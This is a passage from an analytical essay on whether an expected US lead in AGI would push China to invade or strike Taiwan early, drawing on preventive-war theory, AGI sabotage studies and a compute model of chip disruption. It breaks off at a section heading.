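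More recent disputes suggest that China still reacts to setbacks but has become less inclined to shoot. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, Fravel (2016) found that China escalated after Japan detained a fishing vessel in 2010 and bought three of the disputed islands in 2012. By late 2013 the dispute appeared to have stabilized. In the South China Sea, Zhang (2019) found that China had mostly used nonmilitary coercion since 2007, even though its forces had become much stronger.

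National Defense University's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* attributes the absence of direct fighting between China and the United States since the Korean War partly to Beijing's recognition that it was weaker, but warns that this restraint might not hold over Taiwan. If the explanation is right, a growing American lead in AI would give Beijing more reason to fear the future but also more reason to avoid a fight in the meantime.

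### Is China a peaking power?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think China's long peace is a poor guide to its future. In their "peaking power" thesis, a country that has risen quickly is most dangerous when it is strong enough to fight but expects to decline. Their main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. Germany had gone more than 40 years without a major war, and Japan had signed agreements in the 1920s to limit its navy and respect China's territory.

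Writing in Foreign Policy in February 2024, they applied four risk factors to China. Its territorial disputes were becoming harder to settle, with only 4% of Taiwanese considering themselves exclusively Chinese. Its military prospects had improved, after its spending rose tenfold in real terms between 1990 and 2020. Its long-term outlook had worsened, because its economy was slowing, rivals were restricting its access to advanced chips, and it would lose 70 million working-age adults over the next decade. Xi had also concentrated power in himself, and they reported that personalist dictatorships start wars more than twice as often as other governments.

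They also use the thesis to explain why China was mostly peaceful from 1980 to the mid-2000s. The economy was booming, the Soviet threat disappeared, and the PLA could not have taken Taiwan. In *What Will Drive China to War?*, they cite Christensen to support the view that China attacks when it fears its enemies are closing in. FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) makes the related argument that narrowing options and shortening timelines could push Beijing into reckless escalation. It adds that deterrence and ways out of a crisis could keep China from starting a war, whether by choice or because it felt it had to.

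One objection comes from Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, which found that China's leaders tended to compromise in territorial disputes when their rule was under threat, including after the Tibetan revolt, the Great Leap Forward and the Tiananmen protests. This is strong evidence against the idea that Xi would attack Taiwan to distract people from a weak economy. It is weaker evidence against Brands and Beckley's larger claim, because a government can feel secure at home and still expect its country to lose power relative to its rivals.

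Other skeptics doubt that Beijing is in a hurry. Kavanagh, in *How China Will Squeeze, Not Seize, Taiwan*, expects China to gradually increase pressure short of war, and points out that Chinese policy treats unification as historically inevitable. Tischler (2022), in *Can Beijing Maintain its Peaceful Rise?*, argues that a war would endanger the economic rise on which China's other ambitions depend. A declining power can also decide that fighting would make things worse. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union had a huge army and a failing economy, and its leaders gave up their empire in Eastern Europe without fighting the West.

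The peaking-power thesis depends on whether Xi believes China's position will worsen. China's workforce is shrinking, but Xi said in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. If he still thinks so, the main condition for a peaking-power war is missing. An American breakthrough in AI could change his mind, while Chinese success in AI might convince him that the country can prosper with fewer workers.

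### Precedents for a technology nobody can date

Past leaders could usually measure how fast a window was closing. German officers could follow Russian recruitment and railway building, and Israel knew roughly when Osirak would receive its fuel. Even so, forecasts about new weapons were often wrong. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. That forecast was for a device the United States had already built and understood. Nobody has built AGI, and Chinese leaders have no equivalent of Osirak's fuel-loading date for judging when their last chance to act has come.

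That uncertainty could lead Beijing to wait for better evidence, or to attack to stop a breakthrough that isn't happening. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop a nuclear weapons program, as Political Violence at a Glance describes, and found that Iraq no longer had one. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* explains such mistakes by arguing that when a rival's investment is hard to observe, the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

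The statistical studies are also a weak basis for predicting the effects of AGI. Bell and Johnson's model is based on ordinary changes in national power, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. A sudden American advantage from AGI would be far outside most of that experience. In the theoretical model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous kind. But the study uses its historical data, on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, to test a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

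## What studies of AGI and preventive attack conclude

Since late 2024, several researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. They mostly ask whether a state would attack a rival's AI projects, rather than a third country such as Taiwan, and they disagree widely about the danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range and, at the high end, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence.

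### Four variables and a low estimate

Burdette and Demelash, whose working paper RAND published in 2025, assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and ask what it would do to international politics. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes from a later version of the paper:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including how large, fast and lasting it will be;
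- how effective the available kinds of preventive action would be;
- how much each kind would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The risk of attack is high if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they expect the change to come quickly and the first country's lead to last. The risk falls if AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

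Levy asks whether a state could win a war now. With their second variable, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether the attack would stop the state's decline. China, for example, could take Taiwan and still face American AGI a year later. In Burdette and Demelash's account, leaders might risk war if they thought both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Few situations would meet both conditions.

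Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Its main change is to compare "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. Attacks include strikes too limited to count as a war, so the low estimate for war doesn't imply a low estimate for sabotage.

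The second conclusion, which weakens the early-action argument, is that if the United States gets AGI first, it is the likelier attacker, because it would want to stop China from catching up. This fits Copeland's theory that dominant states start major wars when they expect to decline. A country with the only AGI would be dominant, and a close follower would threaten its dominance. The leader might also have new weapons to attack with, while the follower would have to attack a stronger enemy based on a forecast.

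But the finding compares two unlikely events, and it doesn't rule out an attack by the country that is behind. The finding could even give Beijing more reason to fear losing the race, if Chinese leaders expected Washington to use force to keep its monopoly. American analysts already discuss this openly. In the August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that policymakers rehearse when and how Washington would step in to block a Chinese AGI.

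### Would states sabotage a rival's project?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see much more danger, but only under two assumptions: that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does rests on the same assumptions. Katzke and Futerman accept them without defending them and show that, if both hold, the race itself is extremely dangerous.

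Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved military power in a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could match a gradual improvement. A rational Chinese government that expected both the leap and the defeat of deterrence would regard the American project as a threat to its existence. Attacking the project could bring nuclear retaliation, but so could many other wars, and letting the project finish might be just as bad. Beijing might therefore risk a limited attack on data centers and chip plants, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman call this attack preemptive, although by the usual definition it would be preventive.

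The argument that a rival would attack a superintelligence project has three exceptions. A rival would not attack if it failed to see the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project, or believed it could win the race. The first exception contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the second is unlikely because a project of the necessary size could hardly stay secret. The third could well apply to China, which is months behind the United States. As long as Chinese leaders think they have a real chance of building superintelligence first, even this argument gives them no clear reason to attack.

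Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather not race if it could be sure the other wouldn't either. They recommend an agreement with inspections. They do not estimate how likely their assumptions are to hold, so their paper is best read as a warning to people who want a race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will turn to sabotage rather than wait for a rival to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They write that these powers "will act to disable threatening AI projects" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side would know that an open bid for dominance would provoke attacks on its training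 runs or data centers, so neither would make one.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this forecast into three claims and gives a personal probability for each:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
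| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole forecast. The first two alone give 42%, a high probability of some serious Chinese action against American AI, but most of that action need not involve open war. Delaney ranks the possible actions from cyberattacks through covert sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes up to nuclear detonations high above the United States, and thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme ones. An invasion of Taiwan isn't on the list. Delaney says attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but that reverses the order of events in the early-action argument, in which the expected American AI lead prompts the war over Taiwan.

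The list also suggests that a government trying only to slow American AI would have easier and less risky options than an invasion. A cyberattack needs no landing force, and Beijing could deny responsibility for it and try again if it failed. An invasion makes more sense for a government that wants the island anyway and sees the damage to American AI as an added benefit.

There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Nobody has identified when in AI development a country should attack. Delaney adds that the United States could expand its projects in steps too small to seem worth attacking over, although uncertainty about which step would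 provoke China to attack might also deter Washington. Mazarr's most basic objection is to the analogy with Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Deterrence by sabotage would require both sides to keep threatening to strike first.

In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, reaching some fields long before others, so that neither country would face a single moment of defeat. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress strengthens the case for a fast transition, but it is evidence about the speed of AI research, and a military advantage could still take much longer.

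### What nuclear weapons would still protect

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on superintelligence defeating nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this is very unlikely. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

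A country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all the enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense. Such a strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroying them at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that any AI, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the odds of success. The enemy could also make the strike harder by using decoys or by disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines to Qinghai Lake.

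Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear bomb smuggled into the country. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-policed countries, and a desperate government could send small nuclear devices the same way. Fearon also cites North Korea, which is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons, despite having a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. He concludes that AGI would not let any country safely invade a nuclear power that had arranged its forces sensibly.

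If this is right, American AGI would not pose a military threat to the Chinese state's survival, which removes the strongest reason for a desperate attack. But Fearon's argument applies much less to China's ability to take Taiwan. He expects that the first countries to use AGI well on the battlefield might "seize or prevent seizure of marginal territory valued for nationalist reasons". Beijing does not consider Taiwan marginal, but the military logic is the same. The United States could sink an invasion fleet without landing troops in mainland China or trying to destroy its nuclear forces, so China could keep its nuclear deterrent and still be unable to invade Taiwan.

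If Fearon's guess about conventional war is right, this problem is worse for China. He expects AGI to favor defenders once several states have it, because it would improve surveillance and targeting while attackers would still have to expose themselves as they advanced. Ships crossing the Taiwan Strait would be exposed for a long time, so China might find an invasion harder even if it caught up with the United States in AI. This also weakens the argument that China would wait because it expects AI to make invasion easier.

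Nuclear weapons would still give Beijing some influence over the outcome. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If China cared more about Taiwan than the United States did, it might accept more risk and persuade a militarily superior United States to stay out. It would then still have to defeat Taiwan's own forces or frighten the island into surrender. A nuclear threat against Taiwan could work because the island has no nuclear weapons of its own, but a threat to use them on people China claims as its own is less believable than a threat meant to keep an outside power away.

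American AGI could end China's chance to invade Taiwan long before it endangered China itself. The loss that might push China to attack early is therefore more plausible, but also smaller. Patell and Guest think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat. Losing the option to invade Taiwan is a weaker reason to accept that risk, unless Chinese leaders believe that losing the island for good would bring down their government.

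### Mistaken beliefs can start a war

Fearon's argument is about what AGI could do, and Chinese leaders might not agree with it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, focuses on leaders' beliefs in the next chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence fails to stop them. Both the motive and the success of deterrence depend on what leaders expect of AGI. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless would have the same motive as one that was right.

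Mueller assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. The first assumption now looks late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but the argument still holds because Mueller thinks the actual pace matters less than the pace leaders expect. Expectations can also reduce the danger of an attack, since Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, or might be content to develop their own soon afterward.

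AI makes mistaken beliefs more likely than most military technologies do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to count AI. They add that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. So two governments could each conclude that they would probably win a war. A secret cyberattack could make this worse by compromising one side's forces without its knowledge. AI could therefore lead to war through overconfidence as well as through fear of the future. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even an unjustified fear of a nuclear first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

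Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more or less likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how far the other has progressed. A faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage answers that speed is dangerous too, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He adds that a state which thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's remedy depends on openness at least as much as on speed, because a fast but secret American project would leave Beijing with less time to find out what was happening.

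Washington could try to change Beijing's beliefs by promising restraint. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They identify two obstacles. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, and a president who meant the promise could be succeeded by one who didn't. If Beijing were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it for conquest, promises would probably fail. But Beijing would be unsure whether such power was possible, whether the United States would get it and how the United States would use it. Patell and Guest think that, with this much doubt, a modest increase in Beijing's confidence in American restraint could be enough to prevent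 an attack.

A promise of restraint in this sense covers only China's survival. The United States could keep it and still use AI to make Taiwan impossible to invade. A Chinese leader who fully believed the promise would have no reason to fear conquest, but he would still have any earlier reason to act on Taiwan while he could. Only a separate assurance about the island's political status would address that reason.

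The other main proposal is to make attacks less useful. The RAND study that Clark quotes suggests dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race. But spreading out data centers would do little to reduce dependence on Taiwanese chip plants, which are among the hardest sites to duplicate.

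### From AGI to national power

How much Beijing should fear American AGI also depends on how quickly the United States could make use of it. In the CNAS report, Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
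- large-scale misalignment or loss of control over AI;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Only new military capabilities would directly affect a battle for Taiwan. Economic growth could matter more in the long run, but a larger economy takes time to produce a stronger navy. Losing control of AGI could leave the country that built it first worse off than its rival.

None of these effects would follow automatically. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even if AGI devised an excellent way to coordinate a swarm of drones, someone would still have to build factories and organize production, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different interests and incomplete information. Fearon therefore thinks the biggest military advantage may go to the country that best reorganizes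 its defense industry, which might not be the country that invents AGI.

If American forces needed several years to turn AGI into better defenses for Taiwan, Chinese leaders could wait until they saw those defenses being built. In the worked example, a government that could count on such a warning always did better by waiting. The main exception is cyber operations, where China might get little warning because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon thinks that an AGI able to disable an enemy's command systems while protecting its owner's could greatly strengthen the owner's conventional forces, at least for a short time.

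Stokes also divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The argument for acting early applies most strongly to the second phase, if the United States is the country on the cusp. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies applies to the third, when the leader has a monopoly to protect. If China waited, it would be counting on getting AGI itself before the United States could exploit its monopoly. Stokes warns, however, that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. Chinese leaders who planned to attack when the United States was on the cusp might not recognize that phase until it was over.

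## The argument that a US lead would push China to act early

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick set out the early-action argument in five steps:

1. Chinese leaders come to believe that AGI is near and will bring decisive economic and military advantages.
2. They conclude that the United States will get there first.
3. They decide that China can't catch up at its current pace, mainly because it lacks advanced chips.
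4. They see that the American lead depends on chips from Taiwan, so a war there would slow it down.
5. They expect this dependence to shrink as TSMC builds plants abroad, so an attack would do less harm to American AI the longer they waited.

The evidence is strongest for the third and fourth steps. In 2025 China had plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but too few chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business had acknowledged the chip shortage in 2024, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked compute. The evidence is weakest for the first step. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick claim only that fast progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and heated American rhetoric could persuade Xi that AGI is near, not that he already believes it.

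Proponents of this argument also point out that China restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets in 2025, in response to American technology controls. That shows Beijing will retaliate against American supply chains, but it is little evidence of whether Beijing would fight, because an export ban is much easier to reverse than a war.

Several political dates fall close together. The PLA is supposed to be ready by 2027, the Communist Party congress late that year may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also list reasons for Xi to hold back. China has high youth unemployment and a troubled property market, and the PLA has little combat experience and a record of corruption scandals. Beijing may also think that AGI is overhyped and that applying AI in fields such as robotics will bring greater returns.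 Because they expect politics to dominate, their account implies that AI could at most tip a decision that was already close.

The argument that an expected US lead would push China to attack early is hard to test. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could easily attack for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. An invasion in 2027 would therefore not show that AI had caused it.

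In early 2026 a commenter on the same forum argued, without those qualifications, that a rational, fully informed Chinese government would invade as soon as that summer. The commenter reasoned that waiting a year would let American laboratories install another $500 billion of equipment. If AGI came late, the United States would have a robot army to defend the strait, and the next president might be more willing to fight than Trump. Others replied that China was building up its forces faster than the United States, would lose much of its trade if it invaded, and had just gained access to better American chips. They added that a government truly worried about AGI would bargain for more compute and spend more on its own AI. China did not invade that summer, so its leaders either don't share the commenter's beliefs or think the harms of invading outweigh the benefits.

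### Two different reasons to attack

The early-action argument combines two motives that depend on different beliefs. The first is to take Taiwan before American AI makes the island too hard to invade, and it would apply even if Taiwan had no chip plants.

Analysts made similar arguments before AGI entered the debate. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) lists a closing window of opportunity among four variables that might lead China to stop deferring an invasion. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, warns that any American effort to strengthen deterrence could make Beijing use force before its prospects get worse. Bayesian Investor's blog post *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025) applies the same reasoning to drones, where China has a huge lead in production that the United States might one day close. AI would be another way to strengthen Taiwan's defense, and possibly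 a much faster one.

*Deterrence failure in a cross-strait conflict*, from the London research institute IISS, includes scenarios for crises in 2027, 2032 and 2037. In 2027, neither side has a clear technological advantage. In 2032, the United States has one and is certain to intervene, which is close to what Beijing would fear. In 2037, China has the advantage. These are assumptions for thinking through a crisis, but a Chinese leader who expected this sequence would have reason to avoid a war in 2032, either by attacking earlier or by waiting until 2037.

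In the second version, China attacks to cut off the flow of chips and slow American AI. It wouldn't have to conquer the island. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a newsletter article from January 2026, Chinese missiles could easily destroy Taiwan's chip plants, and this would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. A blockade would also stop the chips, and Beijing could later lift it in return for concessions.

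Seizing the plants would be much less useful to China than shutting them down. Defense Priorities points out that the plants couldn't resume production without supplies that the United States and its allies control. Any gain for China would therefore have to come from the United States losing the plants' output.

China could get that gain even if its invasion failed, because the fighting would probably still stop chip production. In the worked example, attacking was worth 2 to China and the status quo 3. Attacking would therefore become the better choice if slowing American AI were worth slightly more than 1, or about one year's control of Taiwan, even if the status quo was safe. But the example counts only war damage and the failure to gain Taiwan as the harm from a failed invasion. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects a failure to be catastrophic for a party that has staked its legitimacy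 on unification.

The two motives could reinforce each other. In the example, attacking to avoid losing the status quo made sense only if China could then hold Taiwan for about eleven years, and slowing American AI would help it do that.

The versions depend on different answers to the same five questions:

| Belief | Taking Taiwan before its defenses improve | Attacking to slow American AI |
|---|---|---|
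| When AGI will arrive | Soon, but not before China could finish an invasion | Late enough for a chip shortage to matter, but before the United States can do without Taiwan's plants |
| How fast AI will improve after that | Fast enough to transform the island's defenses | Only as fast as new chips allow; better software alone would not be enough |
| How long the American lead will last | Long enough to put new weapons in the field | Long enough to be dangerous if China does nothing, but short enough for a delay to let China catch up |
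| How quickly AI will become military power | Within a few years | More slowly if necessary, since the aim is to stop a longer-term advantage |
| What Beijing will be able to see coming | Enough to know that a threat exists, but too little to trust that a later warning would come in time | The same, but earlier, because chips already delivered will keep working |

The last row is a problem for both versions of the argument, because Beijing must be confident enough about American progress to start a war over it, but not confident that it would notice the decisive step in time to react.

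### When a chip shortage would matter

The second version works only if AGI is neither very close nor very distant. If it is months away, American companies already have most of the chips they need, so a war would come too late. If it is many years away, chip plants outside Taiwan will have removed China's leverage.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is an amateur model from 2025 that takes its figures from the *AI 2027* scenario. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) It assumes that Beijing needs about six months to prepare, roughly the time between the first forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the invasion itself. It also assumes that the leading American laboratory's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year in peacetime, and that war cuts the supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18 but leaves installed chips running.

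With a factor of 15, the laboratory would have the following compute, as a percentage of what it would have had in peacetime:

| Time since the attack | With its own chips only | After taking over its rivals' chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 189% |
| 6 months | 57% | 144% |
| 1 year | 34% | 86% |
| 2 years | 15% | 37% |

The last column uses another of the model's assumptions, that the US government responds by giving the leading laboratory its rivals' compute, which multiplies the laboratory's total compute by 2.5. Under that assumption, the attack would speed the laboratory up for about ten months and then slow it down.

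A milder cut would take much longer to work. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations. If the other 38% of supply survived, the laboratory would still have 56% of its peacetime compute after a year. If it also took over its rivals' chips, it would have more compute than in peacetime for nearly three years. The effect on AI would probably lie between the two cases, because the 62% includes chips for phones and other products, while the best AI chips come overwhelmingly from Taiwan.

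Slowing the Americans is also easier than overtaking them. In the model, the leading Chinese laboratory starts with about a ninth of its American rival's compute, and Chinese compute grows fivefold a year, as if the war did not affect it. Even on that generous assumption, with an invasion in March or November 2026, the Chinese laboratory takes about two years after the attack to match the American one's cumulative compute.

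Suppose Beijing decided on war in December 2026. Preparation would take six months, and the shortage would take close to another year to have an effect, so the attack would delay AGI much only if AGI were otherwise going to arrive after about the spring of 2028. China would need until about mid-2029 to catch up. A missile strike would take less preparation than an invasion, but the shortage would take just as long to have an effect.

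The late end of the range depends on when the United States could do without Taiwan's chip plants. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought that unlikely before 2030, and it could take until well into the 2030s. An attack now would therefore be favored if AGI were expected between roughly 2028 and the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 falls before that range, and the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2047 and 2050, fall long after it. The best-known forecast inside the range is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis share that prediction, according to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* (2025).

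The near end of the range is less certain than the arithmetic implies. A company might have enough chips to build the first AGI but too few to run the millions of copies that would change an economy or an army. Cutting the chip supply could then limit US gains even after AGI arrived. But an AGI that was good at improving its own software would need fewer new chips, so an attack would achieve less.

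### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC's expansion in Arizona sets the far end of the range, and the company keeps moving that date earlier. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026), the first plant has produced 4-nanometer chips in high volume since late 2024, and a second is due to start making more advanced 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had originally scheduled the second plant for 2028, but American customers pressed it to move faster, as Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January.

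Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment installation would start at a third plant in September 2027 and that site preparation had begun for a fourth. Both will use even newer processes, and at least one should be running by early 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. TSMC scheduled the groundbreaking for a fifth phase on December 4, 2026, when Trump visited the site. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, put the potential total for Arizona at $365 billion. That figure may count a $100 billion commitment from July twice, in which case the total is $265 billion.

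The number of completed chips matters more than any of these figures. In January 2026, chips fabricated in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and TSMC was applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in the United States. Until American packaging plants can handle the volume, a war would strand chips already made in American factories.

Taiwan's chipmaking capacity is also growing. In October TSMC told investors that it would build 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants on the island over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. The United States could therefore make many more chips at home and still depend on Taiwan for most of its supply. Trump has said he expects the country to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. In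 the Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao doubts that investment in American plants will make much difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of labor and water.

Beijing can see this window closing in advance, unlike the arrival of AGI, because a new plant takes two to three years to build and TSMC announces its schedules. TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that the year's capital spending, then planned at $52–56 billion, would add almost no capacity in 2026, only a little in 2027, and significantly more in 2028 and 2029. If the chip supply were China's only concern, it could wait until shortly before those increases made an attack pointless. In the third row of the worked example, China likewise did best by attacking in the last year before its chances disappeared. Any reason to attack earlier has to come from uncertainty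 about AGI.

### What an attack would cost China

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by 11% in the first year and American output by 6.6%. World output would fall by 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion. The estimate assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland and nobody uses nuclear weapons.

China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States, but a smaller share of its chips. Production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75%, while China would keep its own chips for its own factories and face a shortfall of about 30%. These figures give some support to the second version of the argument, but they cover manufacturing in general, and China would have to fund its AI industry from a much smaller economy. American AI might also suffer more than the model implies,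 because a crash in AI stocks could cut off investment.

At a House hearing in September 2025, the economist Samuel Hammond predicted that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a global depression. Defense One responded that Beijing might accept one if China emerged far stronger. But China would suffer nearly as much damage even if it didn't emerge stronger. The economic damage would begin with the war, while the benefit would depend on AGI arriving within a specific window of a few years, on compute remaining the bottleneck, and on China losing less compute than the United States.

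That last condition may not hold. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. After an attack, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling. It would still have the Arizona plants and whatever Intel could make. If Chinese factories didn't expand faster than American ones, the United States could keep or even increase its advantage in compute. The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, in which case a major war would gain China only that much delay. Another estimate it cites is that world production of processors might fall to the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years.

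Beijing could get some of the benefit of attacking early by buying chips instead. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* argued in February 2025 that China had so far been prudent to wait, because its military and industrial advantages grew every year. If the United States developed militarily important AI while China was cut off from chips, "now the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later". The article therefore recommended selling China the best Nvidia chips and letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC, while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment so that China stayed dependent on Taiwan.

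Selling China advanced AI chips would weaken both parts of the motive, since China would be less afraid of falling behind and would lose more if Taiwan's chip plants were destroyed. By January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. The drawback for Washington is that the chips would also help China build AGI and better weapons. Chip sales also wouldn't remove the motive in the first version of the argument, in which American AI makes Taiwan too hard to invade, unless China's own AI kept pace.

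### Would war speed up American AI?

An attack meant to slow American AI might convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that leaders could recognize AGI's importance during the fighting and start secret crash programs, with each side attacking the other's chip plants and data centers. Washington could also order companies to pool their compute. In the table above, pooling alone more than makes up for the lost chips for most of the first year. The government could also provide money and electricity, and redirect chips from consumer products to AI.

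This is a serious objection if AGI is close, because a year-long burst of effort might be enough to reach it. The objection is weaker if AGI is five years away. Pooling existing chips helps only once, and even an urgent effort would not quickly replace several years of lost chip production. Pooling would also be hard to arrange at short notice. The laboratories are competitors that use different software and different kinds of chips, and the model simply assumes that merging them works.

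A crash program might suit Beijing in one respect, if the two sides damaged each other's projects so badly that AGI came much later for everyone. A government that mainly feared an American monopoly could count that delay as a success. But Beijing would have to expect the United States to suffer the greater damage, whether from China or from its own actions. According to the post, the larger American stock of chips might prove decisive if neither country could make new ones.

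What an attack achieved would depend partly on how much warning Washington got. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11* (2025), part of a report to Congress, found that new landing ships and mobile piers had made China better able to blockade or invade with little warning. Bloomberg Economics also thinks China could hide its mobilization or pass it off as an exercise. But if intelligence agencies noticed the model's six months of preparation, American companies would have time to stockpile chips, and every shipment that arrived before the war would reduce the attack's effect.

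### Taiwan now matters more to Washington

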